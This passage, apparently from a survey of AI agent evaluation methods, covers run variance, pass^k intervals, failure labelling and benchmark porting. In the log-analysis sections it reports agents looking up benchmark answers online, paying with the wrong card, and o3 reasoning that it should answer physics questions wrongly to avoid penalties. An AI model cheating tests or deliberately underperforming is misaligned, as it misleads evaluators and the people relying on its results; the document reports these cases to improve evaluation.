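where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a three-point difference takes four runs per agent. A two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36. The formula treats σ as known, and four overall scores give only a rough idea of it. Evaluators can estimate it better from the variation within each task, as Wang recommends.

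New tasks need far more data. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, is that the paired difference on a single task has a variance of about p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Near 50% this is 0.25, so the number of tasks needed to detect three points with one run each is

2.8² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 2,180

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the rule implies that two such agents get different results on about 125 of them. A three-point lead means that one agent solves 70 of those 125 and the other solves 55. Tossing a coin 125 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

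Repeated runs reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose run-to-run noise accounts for 80% of the variance of 0.25, in line with Wang's results on a set of mathematics problems.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 5 | 785 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 610 | 6,100 |

Under this assumption, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would need about 27 runs each. Few evaluators can run that many, so a three-point lead on a benchmark of this size is usually weak evidence that one agent is better at this kind of work in general.

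### Confidence intervals for pass^k

Estimates of pass^k are less stable than they look, because a single extra failure can remove many successful groups at once. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance for one task with n runs and a success probability of p:

Σ (r = 1 to k) [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

The part in square brackets is the probability that two groups of k runs, picked at random from the n, have exactly r runs in common. Groups that share more runs have more strongly correlated results, so averaging over all the groups reduces the variance less.

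The invented agent's estimated pass^3 on Task B is 10%. Putting its observed success rate of 0.6 into the formula gives a standard error of 28 percentage points for that estimate. If 0.6 is the true probability of success, the true pass^3 is 21.6%, but five runs can only produce an estimate of 0%, 10%, 40% or 100%.

Evaluators combine the tasks' standard errors into one for the whole benchmark the same way they do for pass@1. The hypothetical agent's overall pass^3 of 27.5% has a standard error of about 7 points if evaluators rerun the same tasks and about 24 points if they use new ones.

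The formula is misleading when an agent passes every run or fails every run. Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed success rate instead, which makes the standard error zero in both cases. An agent with an 80% chance of success passes five runs in a row about a third of the time, so the five passes on Task A don't establish that the agent never fails that task.

A published pass^k can be based on very little data, as XiangqiBench shows. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models on 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model can force a win, with three attempts at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a pass@1 of 22.1%. Its pass^3 was 5.9%, which means it won all three attempts on seven positions. GPT-5.5 did so on three positions, for a pass^3 of 2.5%.

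If the 119 positions were a random sample, the 95% interval for Gemini's pass^3 would run from about 3% to 12%, and GPT-5.5's from about 1% to 7%. Chai and colleagues also recalculated the results on random sets of only ten positions. Gemini, the best model, had a pass^3 of zero in 50.6% of these sets, and GPT-5.5 did in 75.5%. Pass@1 also varied widely between sets, mostly falling between 3% and 43% for Gemini.

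A few unusual tasks can also have a large effect on scores. The chess engine that played the defence could not load two of the 119 positions, so a simpler program defended those two. They account for 39 of the 178 wins by all models in the main setting.

Chai and colleagues use a bootstrap to calculate intervals for differences between settings. It repeatedly draws 119 positions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. Each position keeps all its attempts, so the method accounts for the clustering. It can't make up for missing data, though. If a model never won three times on any position, every resample gives a pass^3 of zero.

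### More runs or more tasks

For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of an agent's average score on new tasks than repeating runs on the same tasks. Sediqin and colleagues' 435 runs on 87 tasks give a standard error of 4.2 points, whereas one run on each of 435 similar tasks would give 2.1 points.

But tasks cost money too, since someone has to write each one, solve it and test its grader. Minimizing the error for a given total cost leads to this number of runs per task:

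m = √[(W / B) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)]

With Sonnet's figures, five runs per task are the best choice only if preparing another task costs as much as about 90 runs. That may be realistic for professional tasks that take an expert a day to prepare. In a paired comparison with the variances assumed above, five runs make sense once a task costs about as much as running both agents six times. Evaluators who use someone else's benchmark can't add tasks, so they can only add runs.

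A benchmark doesn't have to repeat every task equally often, because some tasks' scores vary more than others. The standard deviation between Sonnet's runs was 0.007 on the typical task but 0.350 on tasks that moved between score bands. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, repeats only some tasks. It runs a task in four fixed layouts if its standard agent both succeeded and failed on it in earlier rounds and if partial success earns at most half marks. It runs the other tasks once. The overall score varies less than if every task ran three times, and the evaluation needs fewer runs. Repeated tasks get no extra weight, which keeps the average comparable. The drawback is that another agent may be unstable on different tasks.

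Adding tasks can't make every ranking reliable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, including the nine on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well a ranking would hold up under other conditions of the same kind. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, because a model's rank depended on its scaffold. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would add at most 0.10, because the small number of scaffolds limits reliability.

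The high figures for fixed combinations cover the whole range from weak to strong agents, so they don't mean that top agents with similar scores can be told apart. Some of the scaffold effect on τ-bench may also come from the Generalist runs that HAL never graded. Still, anyone who wants to rank models rather than agents should test more scaffolds before adding tasks. For rankings across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

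### When one run per task is enough

One run per task is defensible when evaluators have measured the variation between runs and found it small. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents as they operate a computer, ran OpenAI's Astra model five times on each of 50 tasks. Astra got full marks in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. When the same tasks are rerun, the score from a single run has a standard error of 1.3 points. When the score is used to estimate performance on new tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points, and averaging five runs would reduce it only to 4.6. Measuring this variation takes repeated runs, and another agent would need its own check, but a pilot on part of the benchmark may be enough.

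A single run can also be enough when the difference is large. At the noise levels Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, one or two runs per agent are enough to reliably detect a ten-point gap on the same tasks. If new tasks are easy to create, for example because a program generates them, evaluators should run as many as the budget allows, once each. They should publish the standard error for new tasks with the score.

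One run is not enough to compare agents with similar scores on a small fixed benchmark, to estimate pass^k for k above 1, or to support a claim about an individual task. An evaluator who saw only one of Qwen's attempts at the expense claim would have concluded that the model could nearly do the job or that it had hardly begun, depending on which attempt it was.

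## Labelling why a run failed

A score shows how many runs failed but not why. Developers need to know the reasons to improve an agent or to find out whether the benchmark is at fault. Many benchmarks therefore give each failed run a failure label, such as "step limit" or "reasoning error". These labels describe different things, such as how a run ended or what caused it to fail, but papers often put them in one list.

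### Ending, location and cause

Suppose Task D in the invented data asks the agent to refund a duplicate charge of $49, with a limit of 30 steps. At step 10 the agent fetches the customer's charges. The tool gives amounts in cents, so both charges appear as 4900. The agent reads this as $4,900, decides that the $49 charges must be on another account, and searches other accounts until the harness stops it at step 30.

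An evaluator can label this run in three ways:

- The ending is "step limit". The harness writes this to the log, and nobody has to interpret anything.
- The location of the error is step 10, where the run first went wrong.
- The cause is a misread tool result.

A higher step limit would mostly give this agent more time to search the wrong accounts. Making the tool print "$49.00" would help more. In the other Task D run that hit the step limit, the agent might have read the amounts correctly but checked hundreds of charges one at a time. In that case, a higher limit could be enough. Counting runs by how they ended puts both in the same category.

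Even in this simple case, readers could disagree about where the error happened and what caused it. If the agent had opened the tool's manual at step 3 and skipped the line about cents, a reader could place the error at that step. If the manual never mentioned cents, the tool's designer shares the blame.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs seven agent benchmarks through one shared scaffold, describes a real run of this kind. The agent had to name the richest billionaire, according to Forbes, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It worked out that the country was China, but the Forbes site blocked its requests. It kept rewording its searches and, on its 20th and last step, gave a wrong answer, the only name supported by an article it could open. With saved copies of the relevant pages, it answered correctly in five steps.

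The way the run ended suggests a slow or disorganised agent, but the log suggests that blocked pages caused the failure. The rerun with saved pages is stronger evidence than the log alone because the result changed when the suspected cause did. However, the saved pages were also shorter and cleaner than the live ones, which may have contributed to the different result.

### AgentBench's five endings

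AgentBench, from 2023, sorts runs by how they ended. Liu and colleagues define five categories:

- Complete: the run ends normally, whether or not the answer is right.
- Context limit exceeded: the history of the run outgrows the text that the model can take in.
- Invalid format: the agent does not follow the required output format.
- Invalid action: the format is right, but the chosen action is not allowed.
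- Task limit exceeded: the agent reaches the maximum number of turns or repeats itself for many turns.

The table gives the percentage of runs with each ending, pooled over the models tested. These models are long obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest.

| Environment | Complete | Context limit | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
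| Database | 37.9 | 0.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household tasks | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

"Complete" means that a run ended normally, but how often those runs succeeded varies by task. In the household tasks, 13.1% of runs ended normally and the models' average success rate was 13.0%, so nearly every run that ended normally probably succeeded. In the operating-system tasks, 75.0% ended normally but only 10.8% succeeded. Most failures there were ordinary wrong answers, and the label doesn't show why they were wrong.

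Liu and colleagues take the many task-limit endings as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. That may be right for the knowledge graph, where agents must search a large database of linked facts, but it is less convincing for the puzzles. A puzzle ends early only when the player has recovered the critical parts of the story, so an agent that guessed most of the plot would normally still run out of turns. The 82.5% therefore includes good partial solutions as well as hopeless ones.

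### When a label describes the benchmark

More than half of the database runs ended with an invalid format. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format check there was strict and gave agents no chance to retry. A single formatting error therefore ended the run, even if the agent had the right query. They also suggest that the required format was close to one some models had learned in training, so those models reverted to it.

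UniACE later ran the same database tasks with structured tool calls instead of commands written as text. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and based on the logs, fewer parsing failures probably account for most of the gain. Llama-2-70B's score rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. UniACE kept the original tools' functions and the success rule but changed other parts of the scaffold, so the new call format may not explain all of the improvement. On AgentBench's card game, Llama-2-70B's score instead fell from 21.3% to 0.6%. "Invalid format" describes a mismatch between a model and an interface, and changing either could fix it.

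The other endings also depend on design choices. The household tasks give the agent a long list of permitted actions at every turn, and any action not on the list counts as invalid. Only two of the 27 models hit the context limit, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which Liu and colleagues describe as limited to 2,048 tokens. The harness dropped old messages only once the history passed about 3,500 tokens, which was too late for a model with that limit. If all 27 models attempted the same puzzles, the 3.5% in the table means that almost half of those two models' puzzle runs ended at the context limit.

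These labels are still useful because a developer who sees 53.3% invalid formats knows to check the output format before trying to improve the agent's reasoning. But the figure does not measure how badly the models follow instructions in general.

### Building a list of causes

Labelling the cause of a failure requires a list of possible causes, which researchers usually build by reading logs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents such a list for systems in which several agents work together. Experts read more than 150 trajectories without preset categories, grouped the problems they found, and refined the definitions until independent annotators mostly agreed. The taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

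The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model applying the finished taxonomy reached 0.77 against the human labels. So people can label causes consistently when the definitions are precise, and a model can come fairly close. But agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because annotators using the same definition will tend to miss the same things.

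*FDE-Bench* defines 14 categories for failures to configure software. They cover misread specifications, faults in building, connecting and monitoring the software, and the agent's behaviour, such as giving up early or trying to game the checks. One category, "budget-cap termination", describes how a run ended rather than why it failed. If an agent misreads the specification and then runs out of steps, the run fits both this category and the one for misread specifications.

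FDE-Bench avoids the problem by leaving these 14 categories out of its published counts. Its table instead groups failed runs by which of four layers of checks they failed and by how they ended. The layers test whether the software builds, whether it starts and stays up, whether it responds correctly, and whether it meets other requirements, such as keeping passwords out of plain text. If a run fails several layers, the table counts only the first.

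| First layer to fail | Agent submitted | Step or time limit | Other or unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 24 | 22 | 6 | 52 |
| Readiness | 66 | 43 | 1 | 110 |
| Behaviour | 64 | 33 | 0 | 97 |
| Other requirements | 49 | 5 | 0 | 54 |
| All | 203 | 103 | 7 | 313 |

Recording the two labels separately makes both more informative. Of the 103 failed runs that hit a limit, 38 had produced software that built and started, so they had got further than a count of runs that hit limits would show. Of the 54 runs that failed only at the last layer, 49 ended because the agent submitted its work. These agents apparently treated the work as finished, so a higher limit would probably not have helped.

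Programs assign both labels, so no human judgment is needed. But the layer only shows where the product is faulty, not where the agent went wrong. For example, a bad choice at step 3 may become apparent only when the software fails to start.

Even a correct layer label can suggest the wrong cause. A run by Claude Sonnet 5 failed at the build layer because the grader tried to fetch the finished software from a registry, a step that the instructions had left out. Three other models solved the task, but *FDE-Bench* attributes this failure to the incomplete instructions. None of the 14 categories covers a fault in the task. The nearest one is for mishandling an incomplete specification, which still counts as the agent's error.

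### Asking a model for the cause

Reading thousands of long logs takes people too much time, so many benchmarks use a language model to assign the labels. UniACE's classifier receives the trajectory, any error message and the reasoning behind the verdict, and picks one or more of six categories. Three describe the agent's decisions: parsing failure, tool invocation error and "reasoning deficit". The other three record that the run reached the step limit, filled the context or timed out.

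"Reasoning deficit" was the most common label for three of the four newer models, at 49.2% for GPT-5-mini, 52.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 71.6% for Qwen3-235B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common label was parsing failure, at 37.8%. These percentages are shares of all labels, not of failed runs. For example, if 100 runs fail and all of them are labelled "reasoning deficit", but 50 are also labelled "step limit", then "reasoning deficit" makes up 67% of the labels even though it applies to every failed run.

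A benchmark can avoid this confusion by reporting the share of failed runs with each label and letting the shares add up to more than 100%. Forcing the classifier to choose a single label makes the results easier to chart, but it leaves out one of the problems when a run has two. It seems better to allow several causes and record how the run ended in a separate field.

The reasoning label is also very broad. UniACE defines it as an action that is formally valid but logically inconsistent with the goal, which could describe most failures without a technical error. A developer therefore learns little about what to repair from the 71.6% figure for Qwen3-235B.

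*CocoaBench* (2026), a set of 153 tasks that combine web search, coding and reading images, labels failures with nine finer categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the failed runs of six models, including itself. Of the labels, 54% were for reasoning and planning, 29% for visual problems, and 17% for problems with tools and execution.

The published prompt gives several reasons to treat these shares with caution:

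- It tells the judge that the agent failed and shows it the expected answer. The judge has to explain the failure, not ask whether there was one. If the expected answer is wrong, a correct run still gets a label that blames the agent.
- It asks the judge to lean towards including a category when the match is partial. This inflates the broad categories most.
- It removes the screenshots from the log. The judge then has to decide whether the agent misread an image that the judge cannot see.
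- It allows "other" only when nothing else fits. Fewer than 0.5% of the classified runs got this label, but with "incorrect reasoning" on the list, something nearly always fits. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

Some label definitions assign blame in advance. If a broken tool traps an agent in a loop, the run is labelled "infinite loop" on the grounds that the agent should have noticed. That standard is defensible, but the resulting count doesn't show how many loops began with a broken tool.

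Two examples in *CocoaBench* show how much a label can depend on the explanation given for the failure. In both, OpenAI's Codex has to find the month with the highest profit margin on a dashboard and the year with the most volatile margins, and it answers "May, 26.0%". One example describes this answer as correct but incomplete and classifies the failure as a format error. The other gives the correct answer as March, 15.3%, and classifies the failure as a visual problem because Codex read the underlying data instead of the displayed chart. These may be two separate runs, but the examples contradict each other on whether May is correct.

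The number of failed runs is also uncertain. *CocoaBench* gives 712 in the main text and 722 in an appendix, while its counts for the six models add up to 718. These differences are too small to matter for the overall shares, but the paper also reports no comparison with human labels, which is a bigger problem.

In UniACE, the model that judges success reached a kappa of 0.95 against human verdicts on 300 runs, close to the 0.97 between two people. This agreement supports the success scores but doesn't test the failure labels, because deciding why a run failed is harder than deciding whether it succeeded.

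Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overcount a rare error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 failed runs contain a certain error. A judge that finds 90% of them labels 45 correctly. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 runs, it adds about 48 false labels. The published share would be 9.3% instead of 5%, and more than half of the labels would be wrong. Evaluators who check a sample by hand should therefore report precision, the share of labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the judge found.

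### Finding the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the step where a run went wrong as the one with the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund example this is step 10, provided that the agent would have issued the refund if it had read the amounts correctly. The definition excludes harmless slips and later mistakes that follow from the first.

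The Who&When data set contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in 14.2%. TRAIL, another human-annotated data set from 2025, has 148 trajectories in which a model must find and classify the errors. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

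Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do. The gap between the two Who&When results is likely to last longer, because there are many more steps than agents to choose from and because an agent can make a wrong assumption several steps before it takes a visibly wrong action. Requiring exact agreement on one step is also strict, since a judge that picks step 11 instead of step 10 may still direct the developer to the right part of the log.

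Human labels are an imperfect standard because annotators usually have to imagine what would have happened if the error had been corrected. If the environment can be saved and restored, evaluators can test this by restarting the run several times from the disputed step with the error corrected. They also need to restart it from the same step without the correction and compare the success rates, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

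### What reading logs has revealed

Some of the most useful findings from logs are about runs that nobody would have labelled as failures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* collected logs from 21,730 runs and used language models to search the logs from four benchmarks. The search found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and that others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card.

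The search also exposed faults in the tests. One τ-bench scaffold, which gave the model worked examples, had a data leak, and the team discarded its results after paying for the runs. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. These runs are scored as inability, although the agent was arguably following its instructions.

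*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many more such cases and sorts them by the conclusion they undermine. In some cases, the score is a poor measure of ability. For instance, OpenAI's o3 reasoned in one test that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. In other cases, ability in the test is a poor guide to usefulness in practice, or a good score hides dangerous actions.

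Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. They gave language-model judges the instructions, the log and the reference answer, but not the benchmark's verdict, and asked whether the run should have passed. People then checked each task and found faults in 25 of the 50, close to the 24 that Princeton's leaderboard lists. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

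Withholding the verdict from the judge is clearly better than telling it that the agent failed. However, removing the 25 excluded tasks was bound to nearly double the average pass^5, because the two averages imply that pass^5 on those tasks was only about 1.6%. Kirgis and colleagues had also developed their criteria by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better models failed more often than weaker ones. That is a good way to find unfair failures, but it tends to miss undeserved passes, such as those of an agent that does nothing.

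The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a violation about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. This is their reply to the objection that log analysis replaces one unreliable grader with another, and that the money would be better spent on more runs. The argument is persuasive for narrow questions, such as whether the agent charged a card that the customer had not chosen, but less so for explaining why a run failed, where the results from Who&When and TRAIL were poor.

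The purpose of the analysis determines how accurate the labels must be. Evaluators looking for runs in which an agent deleted a database must not miss any, but they can tolerate false alarms because a person can check the few flagged cases. If they want to publish the share of failures due to a particular cause, missed cases and false alarms both distort the result. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes defining the purpose the first step. In its example, agents attempt 40 hacking challenges, and the purpose of analysing the logs is to check that the evaluation itself worked.

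### Comparing label counts between agents

Failure labels are hard to compare when agents fail on different tasks. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. A fails 20 difficult ones, all through bad reasoning. B fails the same 20 for the same reason and another 40 through format errors. Bad reasoning accounts for 100% of A's failures and 33% of B's, although both agents reasoned badly on the same 20 tasks.

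Dividing by all attempted tasks instead of failed runs fixes this example, since both agents then have a rate of 20%. On the same 153 CocoaBench tasks, GPT-5.4 had 96 failed runs and Kimi K2.5 had 137. Reasoning and planning received 57% of the labels for GPT-5.4 and 55% for Kimi. If the judge gave both models about the same number of labels per failed run, Kimi had almost 40% more reasoning and planning labels than GPT-5.4, despite its slightly lower share.

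Rates per attempt can still miss failures, because an early failure can hide later ones. If a run ends at step 2 because the agent broke the output format, it can't reveal a reasoning error the agent would have made at step 15. UniACE found an example in Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often agents behave safely. Under UniACE's interface, Llama-3.1-70B's safety score fell by about 10 points, to 21.0, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell by about 14, to 22.9. Judging from the logs, more of the agents' actions seem to have gone through, including unsafe ones that parsing failures had previously blocked.

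Researchers can also test a suspected cause by looking for it in successful runs, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. Suppose an agent repeats a tool call in 50 of 100 failed runs and in 25 of 100 successful ones. It succeeds in 25 of the 75 runs with a repeat (33%) and in 75 of the 125 without one (60%). The risk ratio is 0.33 / 0.60, or about 0.56, so runs with a repeated call succeed a little more than half as often as runs without one. If repeats were equally common in successful and failed runs, the ratio would be 1 and the label wouldn't help explain the failures. UniACE and *CocoaBench* label only failed runs, so readers can't make this comparison from their counts.

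A ratio of 0.56 still doesn't mean that preventing repeats would help, because hard tasks may cause both the repeats and the failures. Comparing runs of the same task removes much of this problem, and with enough data a statistical model can also adjust for differences between agents. To find out whether a repair works, a developer has to make it and run the tasks again, including the ones the agent used to pass.

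## How later benchmarks inherit and change these rules

The designers of a new benchmark rarely invent every scoring rule themselves. They take rules from earlier benchmarks, mostly in one of four ways:

- Citing a metric. They apply a formula such as pass^k to their own tasks.
- Copying categories. They reuse a list of the ways in which runs end or fail, sometimes without naming its source.
- Reusing code. They run the original grader inside a new evaluation harness.
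- Porting tasks. They rewrite existing tasks and their graders for a framework that many benchmarks share.

Two benchmarks can use the same formula, such as pass^k, and measure different things, because the formula doesn't define success. A benchmark that reuses another's code inherits its definition of success, along with its bugs and its assumptions about how agents behave.

### AgentBench's endings in two later benchmarks

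AgentBench's five endings from 2023 reappear, in changed form, in at least two later benchmarks.

In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) test whether agents improve when they can see their own earlier successes. Their tasks use databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph, as some of AgentBench's do. They name AgentBench as one inspiration for their framework but list their four failure modes without citing it. The failure modes probably still derive from AgentBench's, given labels such as "task_limit_reached" and "agent_context_limit".

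V-ICAL Bench (2026), which tests learning from videos, also tracks four failure modes. Fan and colleagues describe tracking them as common practice and cite AgentBench and two game benchmarks.

| AgentBench | LifelongAgentBench | V-ICAL Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Incorrect final submission | Dropped |
| Context limit exceeded | Context overflow | Token overflow |
| Invalid format | Format violation | Invalid action |
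| Invalid action | No separate category | Invalid action |
| Task limit exceeded | Failure to commit | Timeout |
| No equivalent | No equivalent | Early termination, such as death in a game |

Several labels changed meaning in later benchmarks, so their counts can't be compared across benchmarks. AgentBench's "complete" includes successful runs, but in LifelongAgentBench's failure analysis "completed" means a wrong final answer. V-ICAL Bench's "timeout" refers to a step limit, not a time limit. Its "invalid action" requires three bad replies in a row, whereas a single formatting error could end a run on AgentBench's database tasks.

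"Failure to commit" means that the agent worked on the task but never submitted an answer. In LifelongAgentBench's operating-system tasks, however, the harness runs the test script no matter how the run ended, so an agent can reach the limit and still pass.

The old categories also fit today's best agents poorly. The four leading models on V-ICAL Bench failed 624 of 1,368 runs. Of these, 506 ended in early termination, the category Fan and colleagues added, and 118 reached the step limit. None ended in an invalid action or a token overflow.

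Token overflow still matters for some other models. Qwen3-VL-235B overflowed in 247 of its 342 runs because its model service accepted only about 131,000 tokens. It scored 12.3, below the 14.0 of an agent that picks actions at random. Fan and colleagues call the overflow an infrastructure-level limitation, but they still count those runs in the model's score. Readers who take the token overflow label to mean that the model handles long histories badly would partly attribute the service's limit to the model.

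Neither benchmark repeats its tasks much. V-ICAL Bench runs each task once per model. The results tables of LifelongAgentBench don't give the number of runs, and two of them report different scores for what looks like the same setting. When shown 16 earlier successes, Llama-3.1-8B solves 75% of the database tasks in one table and 61% in the other. The settings may have differed, but the effects of chance can also accumulate, because the harness shows the agent its recent successful runs and one wrong verdict changes what the agent sees on later tasks.

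### What pass^k measures in other benchmarks

τ²-bench, a 2025 successor to τ-bench in which both the agent and the simulated customer have tools, kept pass^k. Benchmarks with different tasks and graders then adopted it too.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Published measure | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (2024) | Correct final database and required facts | pass^k, up to k = 8 | At least 8 for pass^8 |
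| τ²-bench (2025) | Correct final state, among other checks | pass^k | 4 in the airline files |
| T1-BENCH (2026) | All reference tool calls, parameters and outputs | pass^3 | Apparently 3 |
| Thinkingbox (2026) | A grader that rejects an agent that does nothing | pass^20, using the biased shortcut | 20 |
| XiangqiBench (2026) | Winning a Chinese chess endgame | pass^3 | 3 |

The figure for τ²-bench comes from Liu's re-grading of four airline files, which hold 800 runs of 50 tasks.

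*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) changes the meaning of pass^k the most. It simulates customer service in 25 domains, such as flights, hotels and combinations of the two. It uses the standard formula for pass^k, but a run passes only if it contains every tool call in the reference solution, with the right parameters and identical outputs.

Suppose a customer wants one hotel room. An agent that books the right room and then a second one by mistake can pass T1-BENCH, which doesn't penalize extra calls, but would fail under τ-bench's rule because the final database would be wrong. An agent that finds the right hotel through a different search and books it correctly would pass under τ-bench's rule but fail on T1-BENCH. A pass^3 of 30% therefore means different things on the two benchmarks, even though the formula is the same.

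The strict matching may reject some good work. GPT-5.4 has a pass^3 of only 21.0% on T1-BENCH, but a model judge gives its conversations an average of 4.81 out of 5 for helpfulness. The judge's scores may be too high, or the reference list may be too narrow. Checking the final bookings would help settle the question.

Winata and colleagues set k to 3. All 24 of their overall pass@3 and pass^3 figures are whole multiples of 1/525, which is consistent with 525 tasks run exactly three times each. If so, each task has only one group of three runs, and a single failure lowers its pass^3 from 100% to zero.

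### Porting tasks into Harbor

Harbor is a framework for running agents in sandboxes, originally built for Terminal-Bench. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) describes how contributors ported more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor. Every task has the same four parts: an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks through Harbor takes 102 integrations, one for each agent and one for each benchmark, instead of the 1,760 needed to connect every pair separately.

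The contributors check a port by running the same agent and model on the original and ported versions several times and comparing the average scores. Automated and human reviewers also inspect the code. Comparing averages is sensible, but it can miss a few broken tasks. If a port breaks two tasks out of 100 and the agent would have passed each half the time, the average falls by only one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

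Four ported *GAIA2* tasks reached human review with a defect that made every run time out, regardless of what the agent did. *GAIA2* tasks include events that happen while the agent is working, and the grader waits for those events, but the new code never triggered them. Anyone who looked only at how the runs ended would have concluded that the agents were too slow.

*Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of 34 tasks picked at random from an early version of Harbor-Index, a selection of hard tasks from the ported benchmarks. AI auditors flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of them. The reviewers also found defects the AI auditors had missed, including a wrong reference answer. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 tasks. One made the grader for GSO, a benchmark about speeding up software, run the agent's program twice. The other made the GAIA2 grader mishandle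 special characters.

A bug in one task's grader usually affects only that task, while a bug in shared code can affect many tasks but is easier to repair, since one correction fixes them all. Some GAIA2 graders rejected the reference solution, a fault that maintainers can catch without running any agent.

Other defects came with the original tasks. One task from SWE-bench Pro required exact labels and log messages that the instruction never mentioned. Shi and colleagues selected candidate tasks on which three leading models failed at least two-thirds of their runs, and report that reviewers rejected about a third of these as broken. That rate doesn't apply to all ported tasks, because impossible tasks are bound to be common among those that models usually fail.

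A port can also change a scoring rule on purpose. Harbor-Index converts the measured speedup on AlgoTune and GSO tasks into a pass or fail, and a solution passes only if it beats the best known result. If the best known speedup is elevenfold, a tenfold speedup scores zero. The rule keeps the index difficult, as intended, but a zero no longer means that the agent failed to speed up the program.

Shi and colleagues also changed the number of runs. They ran each task three times when comparing 54 benchmarks, but only once for the 82 tasks of Harbor-Index. GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold passed 23 of the 82, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 17. That lead of seven percentage points is about one standard error if the two scores are independent. Because each task is run only once, Harbor-Index also drops pass^k for any benchmark that reported it.

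### Defaults that set the value of an error

A benchmark inherits its framework's default for handling crashed runs as a scoring rule unless it overrides that default. In UK AISI's Inspect, for example, an error in the scoring code can remove a run from the denominator.

Two frameworks with different scoring rules can even report the same score. Suppose one grades the work an agent has done when it hits a limit and counts infrastructure failures as zeros. On the 20 invented runs, it reports 10 passes out of 20, or 50%. Another gives zeros to runs that hit a limit and drops infrastructure failures, so it reports 9 out of 18, also 50%. The scores match by coincidence and would probably differ for another agent.

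The published results for Harbor-Index don't account for 74 of the evaluation's 1,476 runs. Shi and colleagues sort failed runs into 453 timeouts without an answer, 361 near misses and 445 answers that were far off. Their pass rates imply another 143 successes, for a total of 1,402. Every pass rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 82, which suggests that the missing 74 runs counted as failures. If some of them were infrastructure failures, the scores are slightly too low.

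Defaults also affect reported costs. Princeton's leaderboard HAL uses a logging library that can record one request to a model twice, once for the outer function and once for the call inside it. HAL added up both records. Liu found that the reported token use was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One entry lists $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99. The error depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it distorted cost comparisons between agents.

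### When a new grader scores old runs

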